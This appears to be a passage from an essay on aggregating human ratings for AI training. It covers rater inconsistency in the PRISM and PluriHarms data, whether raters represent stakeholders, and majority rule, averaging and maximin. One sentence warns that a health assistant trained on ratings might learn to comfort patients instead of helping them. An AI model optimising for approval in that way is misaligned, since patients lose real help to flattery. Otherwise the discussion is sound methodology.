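Some ratings may not record a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person rated very similar material more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs in the PRISM data, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100.

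In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs. That overstates the problem, because in more than half of the pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. Among the pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

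Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which PRISM raters gave clearly different scores to identical material. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes (answers from people with no opinion to report) and 14 to be preferences that the raters constructed on the spot. They counted only one as a genuine preference, and it was not yet settled.

Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters' demographic and ideological traits explained little of their inconsistency, so removing inconsistent raters may not silence any particular demographic group. The researchers leave open whether removing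 them produces better reward models.

On the evidence reading, a developer can reasonably give unstable ratings less weight. On the fairness reading, a person still has a claim to good service even if their unstable rating is a poor record of how well the model serves them. Maximin is particularly vulnerable to such ratings because one group's score can determine the choice. If the third group's score of 0.2 came from a few raters, the developer should repeat the question before relying on that score.

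Repeating a question will not reveal that groups understand it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. If the third group scored Output A for support while the others scored it for information, 0.2 and 0.9 would be neither conflicting measurements of one quality nor comparable levels of benefit.

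### Raters and the people they stand for

Being fair to raters does not guarantee fairness to stakeholders, many of whom never rate anything. Suppose a fourth group, which has no raters, would get a benefit of 0.7 from Output A and 0.1 from Output B. Maximin over the three groups of raters selects B. With the fourth group included, the lowest benefit is 0.2 under A and 0.1 under B, so maximin selects A.

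Raters also don't automatically represent the groups they belong to. Coyne argues that a company does not give a lone rater authority by hiring her. Raters can gain that authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their judgments. Companies rely heavily on crowdworkers, who are seldom such a sample. Even a representative rater may prefer an answer that doesn't help her. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant trained on ratings might learn to comfort patients instead of helping them.

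Sometimes a rater judges on other people's behalf, as when a doctor scores advice meant for patients. The doctor is then a source of evidence, and the patients are the people with claims. The developer could use the doctors' scores to estimate how well each group of patients would fare, giving more weight to the more accurate doctors, and then choose an output that is fair to the patients. Maximizing the score of the least satisfied doctor would be a mistake, unless she represented the patients who would fare worst.

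### Majority rule, averaging and maximin

Averaging is most persuasive when raters make independent errors about one quality. It can also be a principle of fairness, because it gives every person's benefit the same weight and counts how much each person gains or loses. Someone who thinks large gains to many people can outweigh a loss to a few has reason to choose Output A even if all the scores measure benefits.

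Majority rule uses less information. If three raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better output and judge independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With 11 such raters, this rises to 92%. But if each rater has a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

Majority rule is also a fair way to settle some disagreements. Each person gets one vote, nobody has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and with only two options nobody gains by voting dishonestly. Coyne calls it the default, particularly when people vote on many issues and those who lose on one can win on another. This justification is weaker if the third group loses on every prompt that matters to its members.

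Choosing one winner may also be unnecessary. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three chatbot responses to a prompt were acceptable. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had majority support. The researchers see this as evidence that people accept answers from several cultural points of view, but it may show only that the raters were easy to please. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted each one independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. A developer could still use the method to look for an answer that most people in every group accept before deciding whose preference should prevail.

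Maximin is easiest to defend when a low score means serious harm, the same people keep losing and nothing compensates them. It is harder to defend when a score of 0.2 means only that some raters dislike an answer's tone. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for different kinds of question. He would treat raters as sources of evidence about the right dose of a medicine, but as authorities on whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. He would leave the chatbot's tone mostly to the company. If two groups of pharmacists recommend one dose and a third recommends another, the developer should find out which dose is correct rather than choose the one that minimizes the least satisfied group's objections.
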